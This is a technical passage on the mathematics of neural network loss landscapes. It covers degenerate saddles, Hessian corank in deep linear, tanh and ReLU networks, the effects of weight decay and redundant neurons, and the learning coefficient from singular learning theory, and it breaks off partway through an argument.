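The loss has no quadratic terms at the origin, so its Hessian there is the zero matrix. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls like t³ along the line u = v = w = t for small positive t. With two factors, the term −uv is quadratic and gives the Hessian eigenvalues 1 and −1. In this example, adding the second hidden layer turns a non-degenerate saddle into a completely degenerate one.

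### Layers of zeros in non-linear networks

Cooper found the same effect in non-linear networks of any width, trained with squared loss. The activation must be smooth with σ(0) = 0, as tanh is. Write W₁, W₂, … for the weight matrices of the hidden layers, V for the output matrix and c for the output bias. Cooper defines two sets of parameter settings:

- In the **star locus**, V and at least one hidden matrix Wⱼ are zero. The biases of layer j and all later hidden layers are zero too, and c is the mean of the labels.
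- In the **core locus**, V and at least two hidden matrices Wᵢ and Wⱼ are zero, where i < j. The hidden biases are zero from layer i onwards, and c is again the mean label.

Every star point is critical. Since V = 0, the network outputs the constant c, and changing a hidden layer alone has no effect. Layer j and the hidden layers after it output σ(0) = 0 for every sample, so changing V alone has no effect either. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output bias c is the average error, which is zero when c is the mean label. Cooper's preprint has the sum of the labels instead of the mean, which must be a mistake. With labels 1 and 3, setting c = 4 leaves an average error of 2, so the point would not be critical.

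At a core point, nearly all the second derivatives vanish as well. The Gauss-Newton term involves only the output biases, because no other parameter changes the output to first order. For the residual term, consider changing two parameters at once:

- If neither belongs to V, the output stays constant because V is still zero.
- If both belong to V, they multiply hidden outputs that are still zero.
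- If one belongs to V and the other is a hidden weight, the last hidden layer still outputs zero. A change to Wⱼ multiplies a signal that Wᵢ has already reduced to zero, and a change to any other matrix leaves Wⱼ in place to block the signal.
- If one belongs to V and the other is a hidden bias, the output can change, but by the same amount on every sample. The residual term multiplies this amount by the errors, which add up to zero.

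When the loss is (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖², H has an eigenvalue of 1 for each output bias and 0 for every other parameter, so it has rank k and corank p − k. Cooper states that there is one positive eigenvalue, which is correct for k = 1.

The proof doesn't use the number of samples, and Cooper stresses that the result holds for deep networks "whether overparameterized or not". A tanh classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, trained with squared loss, has 99,710 parameters. If the second and third hidden matrices and V are zero, W₁ and its biases can take any values, which gives a 78,500-dimensional set of core points. Each has a corank of 99,700, regardless of the number of samples.

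Outside the core, star points have only one zero hidden matrix. Changing it together with V can alter the output at second order, which produces pairs of eigenvalues of opposite sign. If Wⱼ is the zero matrix, the number of pairs is at most k times the width of the narrowest hidden layer from layer j onwards. In the example, this gives at most 1,000 pairs, so H has at least 97,700 zero eigenvalues. These points are usually strict saddles, so a point can have a direction of descent even when about 98% of the eigenvalues of H are zero.

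The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at core points. When V and exactly two hidden matrices are zero, changing all three together usually changes the output at third order. One sign of that change lowers the loss, so the point is a non-strict saddle.

### Deep linear networks

If σ(z) = z, theory gives all the critical points. Ignoring biases, the network multiplies its input by P, the product of its weight matrices. With enough data and a suitable choice of input coordinates, the squared loss is

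L = ½‖P − T‖² + a constant

where T is the k by d matrix that fits the data best and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. Suppose that d is at least k, that no hidden layer is narrower than k, and that T has k different positive singular values s₁ > s₂ > … > sₖ. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions.

Invertible changes of basis in the hidden layers leave P unchanged, so they are symmetries of this network. If a critical point has at least one non-zero weight, these symmetries move it through a continuous family of critical points, which makes it non-isolated and degenerate.

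*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* goes further and states that no critical point is isolated. The origin of ½(uv − 1)² is a counterexample, because a change of basis leaves zero weights at zero. Such exceptions occur only in networks with one hidden layer and equal numbers of inputs and outputs. With more inputs than outputs, some input weights can move away from zero and the point remains critical. With more hidden layers, the same is true of any one matrix while the others are zero.

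In deep linear networks, all critical points other than global minima are saddles. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, prove that there are no non-global local minima under weaker assumptions than earlier work. They require only that the inputs have no redundant coordinates, and they allow repeated singular values.

At each critical point, P reproduces some of the singular directions of T exactly and omits the others. The loss above its minimum is half the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. There are 2ᵏ choices, so there are 2ᵏ possible values of the loss at critical points. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has eight weights. If T has singular values 3 and 1, its critical points are as follows:

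| Singular values reproduced | Loss above the minimum | Corank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 0 | strict saddle |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | strict saddle |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 | global minimum |

In each row, the corank equals the dimension of the set of critical points. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, prove this for all linear networks with one hidden layer and almost all data, so the loss is Morse–Bott at every critical point. They use this result to show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. They conjecture the same convergence for deeper networks, but their proof does not extend to that case because the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles.

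### Which saddles are strict

In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) use the ranks of products of consecutive weight matrices to determine which saddles are strict. If P has rank r < k and reproduces any singular values other than the r largest, the saddle is strict at every depth, because replacing a weaker direction with a stronger omitted one lowers the loss at second order. The saddle in the table that reproduces the singular value 1 but omits 3 is an example.

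If P reproduces the r largest, it is the best rank-r approximation to T, and the type of critical point depends on how the individual matrices produce P. Non-strict saddles occur only in this case, and a saddle is non-strict if at least three matrices have rank exactly r. Changing one or two of them leaves another of rank r, so the rank of P stays at r or below. Since P is already the best matrix of that rank, the loss cannot fall. This argument gives only the intuition. A proof must also cover small changes to all the matrices at once, and the survey provides one. With one hidden layer there are only two matrices, and all saddles are strict.

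A second hidden layer of two neurons gives the example 12 weights. Let diag(a, b) be the 2 by 2 matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and take T = diag(3, 1). These two settings have the same product, diag(3, 0), and so compute the same function:

| W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues | Corank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0) | diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 9 |
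| diag(3, 0) | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 7 |

In the second setting, W₂ already transmits the second hidden coordinate, so changing the lower-right entries of W₁ and W₃ together begins to reproduce the singular value 1 and lowers the loss at second order. In the first setting, the corresponding entry of W₂ is also zero. All three entries must grow before the output changes, so the loss falls only at third order.

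Non-strict saddles of this kind exist for every rank r below k, with the origin as the case r = 0. Training can therefore pass through up to k plateaus, one for each rank, on the way to a global minimum. But only some of the critical points at any of these loss values are non-strict, so the loss alone does not show which type is nearby.

### Rank formulas

Singh and colleagues derive formulas for the rank of H at general weights, critical or not. Let N be the number of weight matrices, M the total number of hidden neurons, and q the size of the smallest layer, including the input and the output. If the inputs span fewer than d directions, d stands for the number they do span. Assume that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, which is true of random initial weights. Then

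rank of the Gauss-Newton term = q(d + k − q)

rank of H = 2qM − Nq² + q(d + k)

They prove the first formula. For the second they prove an upper bound that is usually larger by q², and find in experiments that the formula itself is exact. It can be rearranged to give the corank directly:

corank of H = Σₗ (mₗ − q)(mₗ₊₁ − q)

where m₀ = d, m₁, m₂, … are the hidden widths, and the last m is k. This is the number of weights in a network whose layers are all smaller by q.

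The earlier linear network, with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, has p = 17,400, q = 10 and a Gauss-Newton term of rank 640. At random weights, H has rank 4,000 − 300 + 740 = 4,440 and corank 54 × 90 + 90 × 90 + 90 × 0 = 12,960.

| Weights | Rank of H | Corank |
|---|---|---|
| random initial weights | 4,440 | 12,960 |
| any global minimum | 640 | 16,760 |
| all zero | 0 | 17,400 |

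The second row holds even if the network cannot fit the labels. In a linear network, the residual term depends on the errors only through their correlation with the inputs, and that correlation is zero at the best linear fit. Noisy labels therefore raise the loss at the minimum but do not reduce the corank. Adding biases to every layer increases the rank of the Gauss-Newton term by at most k.

The formula for H does not apply to most saddles, because the weight matrices lose rank there. For the network with two neurons in every layer, the formula gives a corank of 0, but two of the three kinds of saddle have corank 3.

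Depth also affects the non-zero eigenvalues. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and weights, the Gauss-Newton term of a deep linear network has only two distinct non-zero eigenvalues, and the larger is exactly N times the smaller. A gap in a measured spectrum can therefore come from the number of layers rather than from structure in the data.

For ReLU networks, Singh and colleagues prove a much weaker bound. It covers one hidden layer without biases, at a minimum where the residual term vanishes. If m neurons are active on at least some inputs, and the inputs on which each one is active span all d directions, then

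rank of H ≤ m(d + k − 1)

With 64 inputs, 100 active neurons and 10 outputs, there are 7,400 weights and the rank is at most 7,300. The corank is therefore at least 100, one for each neuron, which rescaling symmetry already guarantees. The linear network of the same size has many more symmetries and a corank of 6,760 at its minima. Singh and colleagues call the bound pessimistic but value it because it proves that the minimum is degenerate without assuming over-parameterisation.

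### The origin under weight decay

Weight decay affects strict and non-strict saddles differently. Adding ½λ(u² + v²) to ½(uv − 1)² changes the eigenvalues at the origin to λ + 1 and λ − 1, so the origin remains a saddle for λ below 1. Adding ½λ(u² + v² + w²) to ½(uvw − 1)² makes all three eigenvalues at the origin equal to λ. For any λ > 0, this turns the completely degenerate saddle into a non-degenerate local minimum, where the network outputs zero for every input.

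The number of weights also affects how the best solution changes as λ increases. With two weights, their common size is √(1 − λ), which shrinks smoothly to zero at λ = 1. With three, the common size jumps from about 0.79 to zero when λ passes about 0.40.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, analyse this behaviour in linear networks with many inputs and outputs. As weight decay increases, the network loses the singular directions of the data one by one. These changes are gradual with one hidden layer and abrupt with more. Solutions that reproduce only some of the directions are saddles without weight decay, but between these changes they can become local minima. The minima still have exact zero eigenvalues because rotating the hidden layers' bases leaves the loss unchanged.

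### Redundant neurons at the core

At every core point, the network computes a constant function, which needs no hidden neurons, so all its hidden neurons are redundant. Cooper's claim that the result does not require over-parameterisation is therefore correct only if the term means having more parameters than data. If it means having redundant neurons, the core is over-parameterised by construction.

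The corank depends on the number of zero factors between the input and the output, as well as on redundancy. Take a tanh network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and both biases, trained on labels that correlate with the input. If both weights and the hidden bias are zero and the output bias is the mean label, the point is critical and has corank 1 out of 4 parameters. With a second hidden layer of one neuron, the network has 6 parameters and the corank at the corresponding point is 5. Both networks compute the same constant at these points and every neuron in both is redundant, but the deeper network has three zero factors between the input and the output instead of two.

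Redundant parameterisation does not explain the degeneracy either. Core points in tanh networks are just as degenerate as those in deep linear networks, even though tanh rules out changes of basis between layers.

### Whether training comes near these saddles

Cooper leaves open whether the core can attract gradient descent from a set of starting points with positive volume. Some degenerate saddles can. Cooper's example is x³ + y³, for which every starting point with positive x and y flows to the saddle at the origin.

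For linear networks, conserved quantities rule this out at the origin. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps on ½(uvw − 1)² keeps u² − v² and v² − w² constant, so it can reach the origin only if all three weights start with equal absolute values, which has probability zero under random initialisation. Chitour and colleagues prove the matrix version of this law for all linear networks. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves more general avoidance theorems for a class of saddles that includes some non-strict saddles of linear networks. Neither result covers Cooper's whole core in tanh networks.

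Even if training does not converge to a saddle, it can spend a long time nearby. Suppose that all N weights in a product of numbers start at z = 0.01. They stay equal, and each grows at the rate

dz/dt = zᴺ⁻¹(1 − zᴺ)

The time needed to reach 0.5 is about 4 for N = 2, 98 for N = 3 and 5,000 for N = 4. Halving the starting weights adds a fixed delay at a strict saddle but multiplies the delay at a saddle of higher order, by about two for N = 3 and four for N = 4. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds the same logarithmic and power-law delays for smooth activations with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. In those networks, the delay depends on the number of layers that suppress the signal, which can be smaller than the total depth.

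Achour and colleagues compared strict and non-strict saddles by using Adam to train linear networks with five weight matrices. They started from random points near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam escaped quickly from strict saddles, but in most runs it needed many more passes through the data to leave non-strict ones. Someone who stopped training near a non-strict saddle could mistake it for a global minimum, since the gradient is tiny there and H has no clearly negative eigenvalue.

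These runs were deliberately started near saddles. Whether ordinary training encounters them depends mainly on the size of the initial weights. The survey on linear networks simulated a network with five weight matrices and 198 weights. When the weights started near zero, the network learned the singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each. When they started further from zero, it learned the singular values together and converged orders of magnitude faster. Achour and colleagues reinterpret an earlier convergence proof to show that sufficiently wide linear networks encounter no non-strict saddles under Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that keeps signals roughly the same size from layer to layer.

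Lejay and colleagues also saw gradient descent bypass saddles in their experiments. It quickly approached what they call the critical thalweg, named after the line of lowest points along a valley. This is the set of matrices P for which no linear transformation of the inputs would lower the loss. It contains the product matrix of every critical point, but the loss can keep falling along it towards the global minimum.

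Degenerate saddles can be a greater obstacle in non-linear tasks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses them to explain how a problem can be hard for stochastic gradient descent even if its landscape has no bad local minima. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a set of inputs is odd or even. At its saddle, the loss falls only when many parameters change in a coordinated way, so the gradient nearby is very weak.

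Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, move the point where the signal vanishes. In a linear network with one neuron per layer, they change the product uvw to (1 + u)(1 + v)(1 + w). The completely degenerate saddle is then at u = v = w = −1, and small initial weights leave the signal almost unchanged.

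## What remains when data are plentiful

The Hessian can have zero eigenvalues even when a network has more samples than parameters, so a shortage of data is not their only cause. The expected loss corresponds to unlimited data. Arjevani calculates its Hessian for several small networks and finds a large corank in each, but most of the zeros come from layers or neurons that the task does not need.

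### A regression problem with unlimited data

In one of Arjevani's problems, the d input coordinates are independent standard normal variables and the label is σ(x₁) + … + σ(x_d), where σ is the ReLU. The network has two hidden layers of d neurons each and one output:

f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

It has 2d² + 3d + 1 parameters. Arjevani studies a family of exact fits in which the first hidden layer computes the numbers σ(xᵢ), possibly reordered and rescaled, and all entries of W₂ and b₂ are positive. The second hidden layer then receives only non-negative numbers, so its neurons are active on every input and its ReLUs change nothing. Near these fits, the network computes

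f(x) = W₃W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + W₃b₂ + b₃

At an exact fit, the kernel of H consists of the parameter changes that leave every output unchanged to first order. In the simplified formula, W₂, W₃, b₂ and b₃ have d² + 2d + 1 entries but affect the output only through the d entries of W₃W₂ and the number W₃b₂ + b₃. This gives d² + d kernel directions. Rescaling the neurons of the first hidden layer gives another d, so the corank is d(d + 2). For d = 4, 24 of the 45 eigenvalues are zero, and for d = 100, 10,200 of the 20,301 are. More data cannot reduce the corank, because these parameter changes have no first-order effect on the output for any input.

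Rescalings in the two layers account for 2d of the zeros. The other d² come from parameter changes that preserve the output only where the second layer is always active, so these changes are not symmetries of the whole loss.

Some of these zeros persist at points that are not critical. Arjevani proves that H has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues at almost every point where W₂ and b₂ are positive, for any loss and any data. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

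1. Take a change v to W₂ and b₂ that leaves W₃W₂ and W₃b₂ the same. There are d² − 1 independent changes of this kind.
2. Adding v preserves the output here and at all nearby points with the same W₃. Moving along v can therefore change only the W₃ entries of the gradient, so Hv is zero outside those d entries.
3. Multiplying W₃ by a number does not disturb the balance in step 1, so Hv is also perpendicular to W₃. That leaves d − 1 dimensions for Hv.
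4. The kernel of H therefore has dimension at least d² − 1 − (d − 1) = d(d − 1).

For d = 4, this guarantees 12 zeros. The region has positive volume but is small. If the 20 weights and biases of the second layer have random signs, the chance that all are positive is about one in a million.

The zeros also depend on the ReLU being exactly linear for positive inputs. When Arjevani replaced it with GELU, a smooth activation that only approaches a straight line, these directions were no longer in the kernel. In a two-class network with five neurons in each hidden layer, the GELU spectrum was consistent with having no zeros beyond those that logit shifts guarantee.

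### The same target without the second layer

A network with one hidden layer of d neurons already fits this target exactly. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) analyse such networks in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, using the expected squared loss with normally distributed inputs. The labels come from a teacher network of r ReLU neurons whose input weights are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The trained student network has m ReLU neurons. Neither network has biases, and all output weights are fixed at 1, which rules out rescaling.

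If m = r, the global minima are the r! reorderings of the teacher's neurons. Safran and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue of H at these points is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. The corank is therefore 0, and each minimum is isolated. When r = d, the teacher's target is Arjevani's sum of ReLUs, up to a rotation of the inputs, so the architectures can be compared directly:

| Student network | Parameters | Rank of H | Corank | Corank for d = 4 |
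|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases, output weights fixed | d² | d² | 0 | 0 |
| One hidden layer, all weights and biases trainable | d² + 2d + 1 | d² + d + 1 | d | 4 |
| Two hidden layers, all weights and biases trainable | 2d² + 3d + 1 | d² + d + 1 | d(d + 2) | 24 |

The second hidden layer adds d² + d parameters and exactly as many zero eigenvalues. It does not raise the rank at all.

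Even with two hidden layers, most of the neurons in the second are redundant. One always-active neuron would be enough, since it could sum the σ(xᵢ) and pass on the total. A network with a single neuron in its second layer has corank d + 2. Each of the other d − 1 neurons has d + 2 parameters (d incoming weights, a bias and an output weight), and at an exact fit a redundant neuron adds one zero eigenvalue per parameter. The total corank is therefore (d + 2) + (d − 1)(d + 2) = d(d + 2), which is Arjevani's number. So the example disproves the explanation based on comparing parameters with data, but its network is still over-parameterised in the sense of having redundant neurons.

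Arjevani finds the same pattern in a simplified version of AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The target is again the sum of the ReLUs of the inputs, here the pixels of an image. For images of 10 by 10 pixels, H has 108 non-zero eigenvalues at the fits studied, regardless of the number and width of the layers after the first. All layers after the first again act linearly.

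### One neuron more than the teacher

Adding one neuron to the matched student makes its minima degenerate. Two student neurons can now share a teacher neuron v, with input weights αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1, so the isolated minima become continuous families. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the two neurons are active on the same inputs, so adding any vector u to one neuron's input weights and subtracting it from the other's does not change the output to first order. This gives the Hessian d kernel directions, one of which runs along the family of minima.

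The other directions turn the two neurons away from each other, and the loss rises along them at third order. After a turn of size δ, the output is wrong only for inputs close enough to the boundary v·x = 0 that one neuron fires without the other. The error on these inputs and the probability of drawing one are both of order δ, so the expected squared error is of order δ³. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, prove this rate for a similar network whose activation is the absolute value. With one student neuron per teacher neuron, the loss is of order δ², and they credit earlier papers with proving that the Hessian is positive definite in that case.

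Safran and colleagues show that the extra neuron makes the landscape harder to analyse. H has a negative eigenvalue at points arbitrarily close to every global minimum where the loss is twice differentiable. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails near these minima, so the usual proof of exponential convergence does not apply. Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker inequality for their network. Once the loss is small enough, the length of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss. Gradient descent then still converges to a perfect fit, but their bound on the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

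In experiments, the matched student's non-global minima are also non-degenerate. Safran and colleagues ran gradient descent 500 times for each teacher size from 6 to 100 neurons, stopping only when the gradient's length was at most 10⁻¹². The smallest eigenvalue of H was positive at every minimum they found. They also subtracted the Gauss-Newton part, which is half the identity matrix, from each neuron's own block of H, and the remainder always had a negative eigenvalue. By their theorem, splitting any neuron into two positive shares at any of the non-global minima therefore produces a saddle. In this problem, degeneracy appears only when the student has more neurons than the teacher.

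### Two clusters of points

The degeneracy in Arjevani's classification example is harder to attribute to redundancy. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs classifies points from two normally distributed clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This is the network with 18 parameters and a Hessian of corank 12, of which rescalings and logit shifts explain 7.

The other five zeros follow from how the network solves the task. The best possible classifier makes the two logits differ by 2s, where s = x₁ + x₂. In the family of minima that the Adam optimiser consistently reached, the first hidden layer computes σ(s) and σ(−s), and each value goes to its own neuron in the second. Inputs with s > 0 therefore use one path through the network and inputs with s < 0 use the other.

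- Two weights connect one path to the other. They are negative, and they carry a signal only when the neuron that receives it is already off. Changing either slightly has no effect, which gives two zeros.
- Each path has a bias in both hidden layers, but only the sum of the two matters to first order. This gives another two.
- A change in the difference between the output biases has the same first-order effect as a suitable change in the paths' biases, which gives the fifth.

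No neuron can be removed if the network must keep two hidden layers, because a layer with a single ReLU neuron would make the output constant on half of the plane. But the best logits are linear in x, so a network with no hidden layers could compute them. The neurons therefore count as redundant only if the smaller network is allowed to have fewer hidden layers.

Arjevani varied the spread of the clusters, adjusted the weights to remain optimal, and found the same kernel dimension throughout, so the corank is not peculiar to the chosen data either. Wider networks trained on the same data converged to embedded copies of these minima.

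### Why the eigenvalues form groups

The same two paths also explain the non-zero eigenvalues. Without output biases, no parameter affects both paths, apart from the logit shifts that don't affect the loss. The data stay the same if we reverse the sign of x and swap the labels. The non-zero part of H therefore consists of two blocks that are identical up to sign changes, so its eigenvalues form three equal pairs. Restoring the output biases, which affect both paths, splits two of the pairs. Arjevani proposes that the two large eigenvalues that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun observed come from splitting the largest pair.

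More generally, if an orthogonal matrix P leaves the Hessian H unchanged, so that PᵀHP = H, then P maps each eigenvector of H to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For example, if H is unchanged by every reordering of its d coordinates, all its diagonal entries equal some number a and all its off-diagonal entries equal some number b. Its eigenvalues are a + (d − 1)b, which occurs once, and a − b, which occurs d − 1 times.

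Arjevani points out that H can have symmetries that the weights lack. In the two-cluster network, exchanging the paths usually changes the weights, because the two connecting weights can differ. The exchange leaves H unchanged because these weights have no first-order effect on the output. An argument limited to transformations that leave the weights unchanged would miss this symmetry and could not explain the pairs.

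For more classes, Arjevani starts from an idealised problem in which the k cluster centres are perpendicular and equally long. Reordering the classes then leaves the problem unchanged, and this symmetry forces many eigenvalues to coincide in groups of k − 1. Moving the centres to random positions breaks the symmetry and splits one of the groups into k − 1 separate large eigenvalues. This would explain why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

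With 15 classes, 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons and no biases, the idealised problem has 1,800 parameters. At the minimum studied, 960 Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero. Of the other 840, 29 stay away from zero as the number of classes grows, and the rest shrink towards it. Symmetry can therefore explain most of the bulk near zero in this example, but almost half of that bulk consists of small nonzero eigenvalues, which do not contribute to the corank.

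The Hessian also has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero at random initial weights. For two classes and two equally wide hidden layers, Arjevani proves a lower bound, valid for any data, on the number of eigenvalues between 0 and any chosen threshold. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and the two clusters above, the bound implies that, with probability at least 90%, at least 91% of the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1. The bound applies to the Hessian that automatic differentiation computes, which omits the curvature from ReLU kinks.

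### Inputs that leave weights unused

Some zero eigenvalues come from the data but do not disappear when more data are added. If every input is perpendicular to some vector u, adding u to the input weights of a first-layer neuron does not change the network's output on the data. As with logit shifts, this holds at every parameter setting, so the direction lies in the kernel of H whether or not the point is critical. If the inputs span only s of the d input dimensions, each first-layer neuron therefore contributes d − s zero eigenvalues, for any activation and any loss.

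In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are blank in all 60,000 training images. In the image classifier with 100 hidden neurons, each blank pixel has 100 weights, so at least 6,700 of the Hessian's 79,510 eigenvalues are zero everywhere. That is more than 30 times as many as rescalings and logit shifts produce. In Sagun, Bottou and LeCun's MNIST network with two hidden neurons, the blank pixels account for at least 134 of the 1,600 eigenvalues. Linear relations between the other pixels could add more zeros.

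Whether blank pixels make a network over-parameterised depends on which inputs we use to compare functions. Two networks that differ only in the weights of blank pixels compute the same function on the training images, so the parameterisation is redundant there, but they compute different functions on images with ink in the corners. A slight change to the data also makes the corresponding zero eigenvalues of the Hessian nonzero, though they stay small. If a pixel's values are around 0.01 instead of 1, the second derivatives for its weights are about 10,000 times smaller.

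A small transformer in Arjevani's paper combines unused input directions with parameters that multiply each other. Its task is to infer from examples in a prompt whether a rule adds or subtracts 1, then apply the rule to a new number. The trainable parameters are a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. If each has length 64, there are 192 parameters, and the corank at the exact fit studied is 189:

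- The query and key vectors are both zero at the fit. They affect the attention scores only through a product, so changing either one alone has no effect. This gives 128 zeros.
- All the token vectors lie in a space of three dimensions, so 61 of the 64 directions for the value vector have no effect on the output.

### Neurons that never fire

Dead ReLU neurons also produce zero eigenvalues. With unlimited normally distributed data, a neuron in the first hidden layer can be dead only if all its input weights are zero. Otherwise, some inputs lie far enough in the direction of its weights to activate it.

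Dead neurons can remain in the second hidden layer even with unlimited data. A neuron there receives only non-negative numbers, so it never fires if its weights and bias are all negative. In the regression problem with two hidden layers, up to d − 1 of the d second-layer neurons can be dead at an exact fit. Arjevani shows that the corank is d(d + 2) whether or not any of them are dead. A redundant neuron adds d + 2 zero eigenvalues whether it is always off or always on, so dead neurons do not cause additional degeneracy at these fits.

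### Zero eigenvalues by coincidence

An eigenvalue can also be zero because the labels happen to have particular values. One example is the network f(x) = tanh(wx), which has a single weight, trained on two samples at x = 1 and x = 2. If the labels are about 1.255 and 0.019, the first and second derivatives of the squared loss are both zero at w = 0.5, so this critical point is degenerate. The network is not over-parameterised in any of the four senses, because it has one parameter and two labels to match, its only neuron is not redundant, and different weights give different functions.

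A small change in a label is enough to remove this kind of degeneracy. Lowering the first label by 0.05 replaces the degenerate point with two non-degenerate ones, a minimum near w = 0.38 and a maximum near w = 0.68. Raising it by 0.05 leaves no critical points.

A coincidence usually gives a corank of only 1, because each further zero eigenvalue requires extra conditions. Symmetric data can make a larger corank much less of a coincidence. In the reordering example above, the single equation a = b makes d − 1 eigenvalues vanish together.

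A critical point can change type as a problem varies. Arjevani points to earlier work with Field in which saddles become minima and minima become saddles as layer widths change. If one treats the width as continuous and follows a critical point smoothly, an eigenvalue must pass through zero when its type changes. But real widths are whole numbers, so the eigenvalue can be negative at one width and positive at the next without any actual network having a degenerate point.

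### What generic labels rule out

For the squared loss, a classical argument shows that such coincidences occur for almost no labels, at least where the matrix J of first derivatives has rank p. J can have rank p only if there are at least as many label values as parameters. As before, F(θ) is the vector of all kn outputs, r = F(θ) − y and L = ‖r‖².

1. Every critical point gives a pair (θ, r) with Jᵀr = 0. Where J has rank p, this equation leaves kn − p dimensions for r at each θ. The pairs therefore form a smooth surface of dimension p + (kn − p) = kn, the same as the space of labels.
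2. Each pair determines its labels, y = F(θ) − r. Suppose that we move along the surface by (v, ρ), where v is the change in θ and ρ the change in r. To stay on the surface, the step must satisfy (Σⱼ rⱼ∇²Fⱼ)v + Jᵀρ = 0, and it changes the labels by Jv − ρ.
3. If the labels stay the same to first order, then ρ = Jv. Substituting this into the equation in step 2 gives ½Hv = 0. The map from pairs to labels therefore has a singular derivative exactly where H is singular.
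4. By Sard's theorem, the labels that come from singular points have zero volume.

So for almost every choice of labels, every critical point where J has rank p is non-degenerate. The tanh network with one input, 10 hidden neurons and one output has 31 parameters. If no neuron is redundant, the derivatives of the output with respect to these parameters are linearly independent functions of the input, and 100 samples in general position are enough for J to have rank 31. For almost every choice of labels, then, all of this network's degenerate critical points have redundant neurons.

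For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m neurons and one output, J cannot have rank p, but the argument still works after removing one rescaling direction per neuron. Almost all labels then give a corank of exactly m at points away from the kinks where J has rank p − m.

The theorem does not cover points where J has lower rank, which include all points with redundant neurons. At these points the corank depends on the residual term and can be zero, as at the origin of the tanh networks discussed earlier. For simpler models, there are results for generic data that cover every critical point, such as the theorem of Chitour and colleagues on linear networks with one hidden layer.

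Real labels can also be exceptional. The circle of minima in the earlier example with activation z² exists because the label ‖x‖² has the same rotational symmetry as the inputs. On a finite sample, J has rank 2 at those minima, so almost any small change to the labels would make all nearby critical points non-degenerate. Random label noise does this with probability one, but the eigenvalues it moves away from zero can remain too small to measure.

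## What the corank leaves out

The corank of a minimum doesn't measure how fast the loss rises in the directions without curvature. For example, the corank at the origin is 1 for both x² and x² + y⁴, although only x² stays constant along the y-axis. The learning coefficient λ distinguishes such cases. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian statistics for models with degenerate optima. This section doesn't use λ for eigenvalues or the strength of weight decay.

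### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum θ* whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point, then as ε shrinks

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(μ−1)

where c is a positive constant and μ is a whole number called the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this law from Watanabe's work on whole parameter spaces to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. A lower λ means that more of the nearby parameter settings are almost optimal. These are the values for some functions of two variables on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1:

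| Function | Corank at the origin | Area where the function is below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0 | πε | 1 |
| x² | 1 | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | about 3.5 ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x²y² | 2 | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 2 | about 3.7 √ε | 1/2 |

For x² + y⁴, the condition limits x to a range of size √ε and y to a range of size ε^(1/4), so the area scales as their product, ε^(3/4). If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the area falls by a factor of 100 for x² and 1,000 for x² + y⁴. The functions x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y² have the same λ and corank, but x²y² has multiplicity 2, which adds a logarithmic factor to its area. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the area is about 0.032 for x²y² and 0.0037 for x⁴ + y⁴.

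Like the corank, λ is unchanged by a smooth invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove. But λ depends on how a function is parameterised as well as on the function itself. In one of their examples, a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). λ is 1/2 when the model learns f₁ and 1/16 when it learns f₂, even if f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table.

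### How the corank limits λ

The corank does not determine λ, but it confines it to a range. At a minimum of an analytic loss whose Hessian has rank r and corank c, the argument has four steps:

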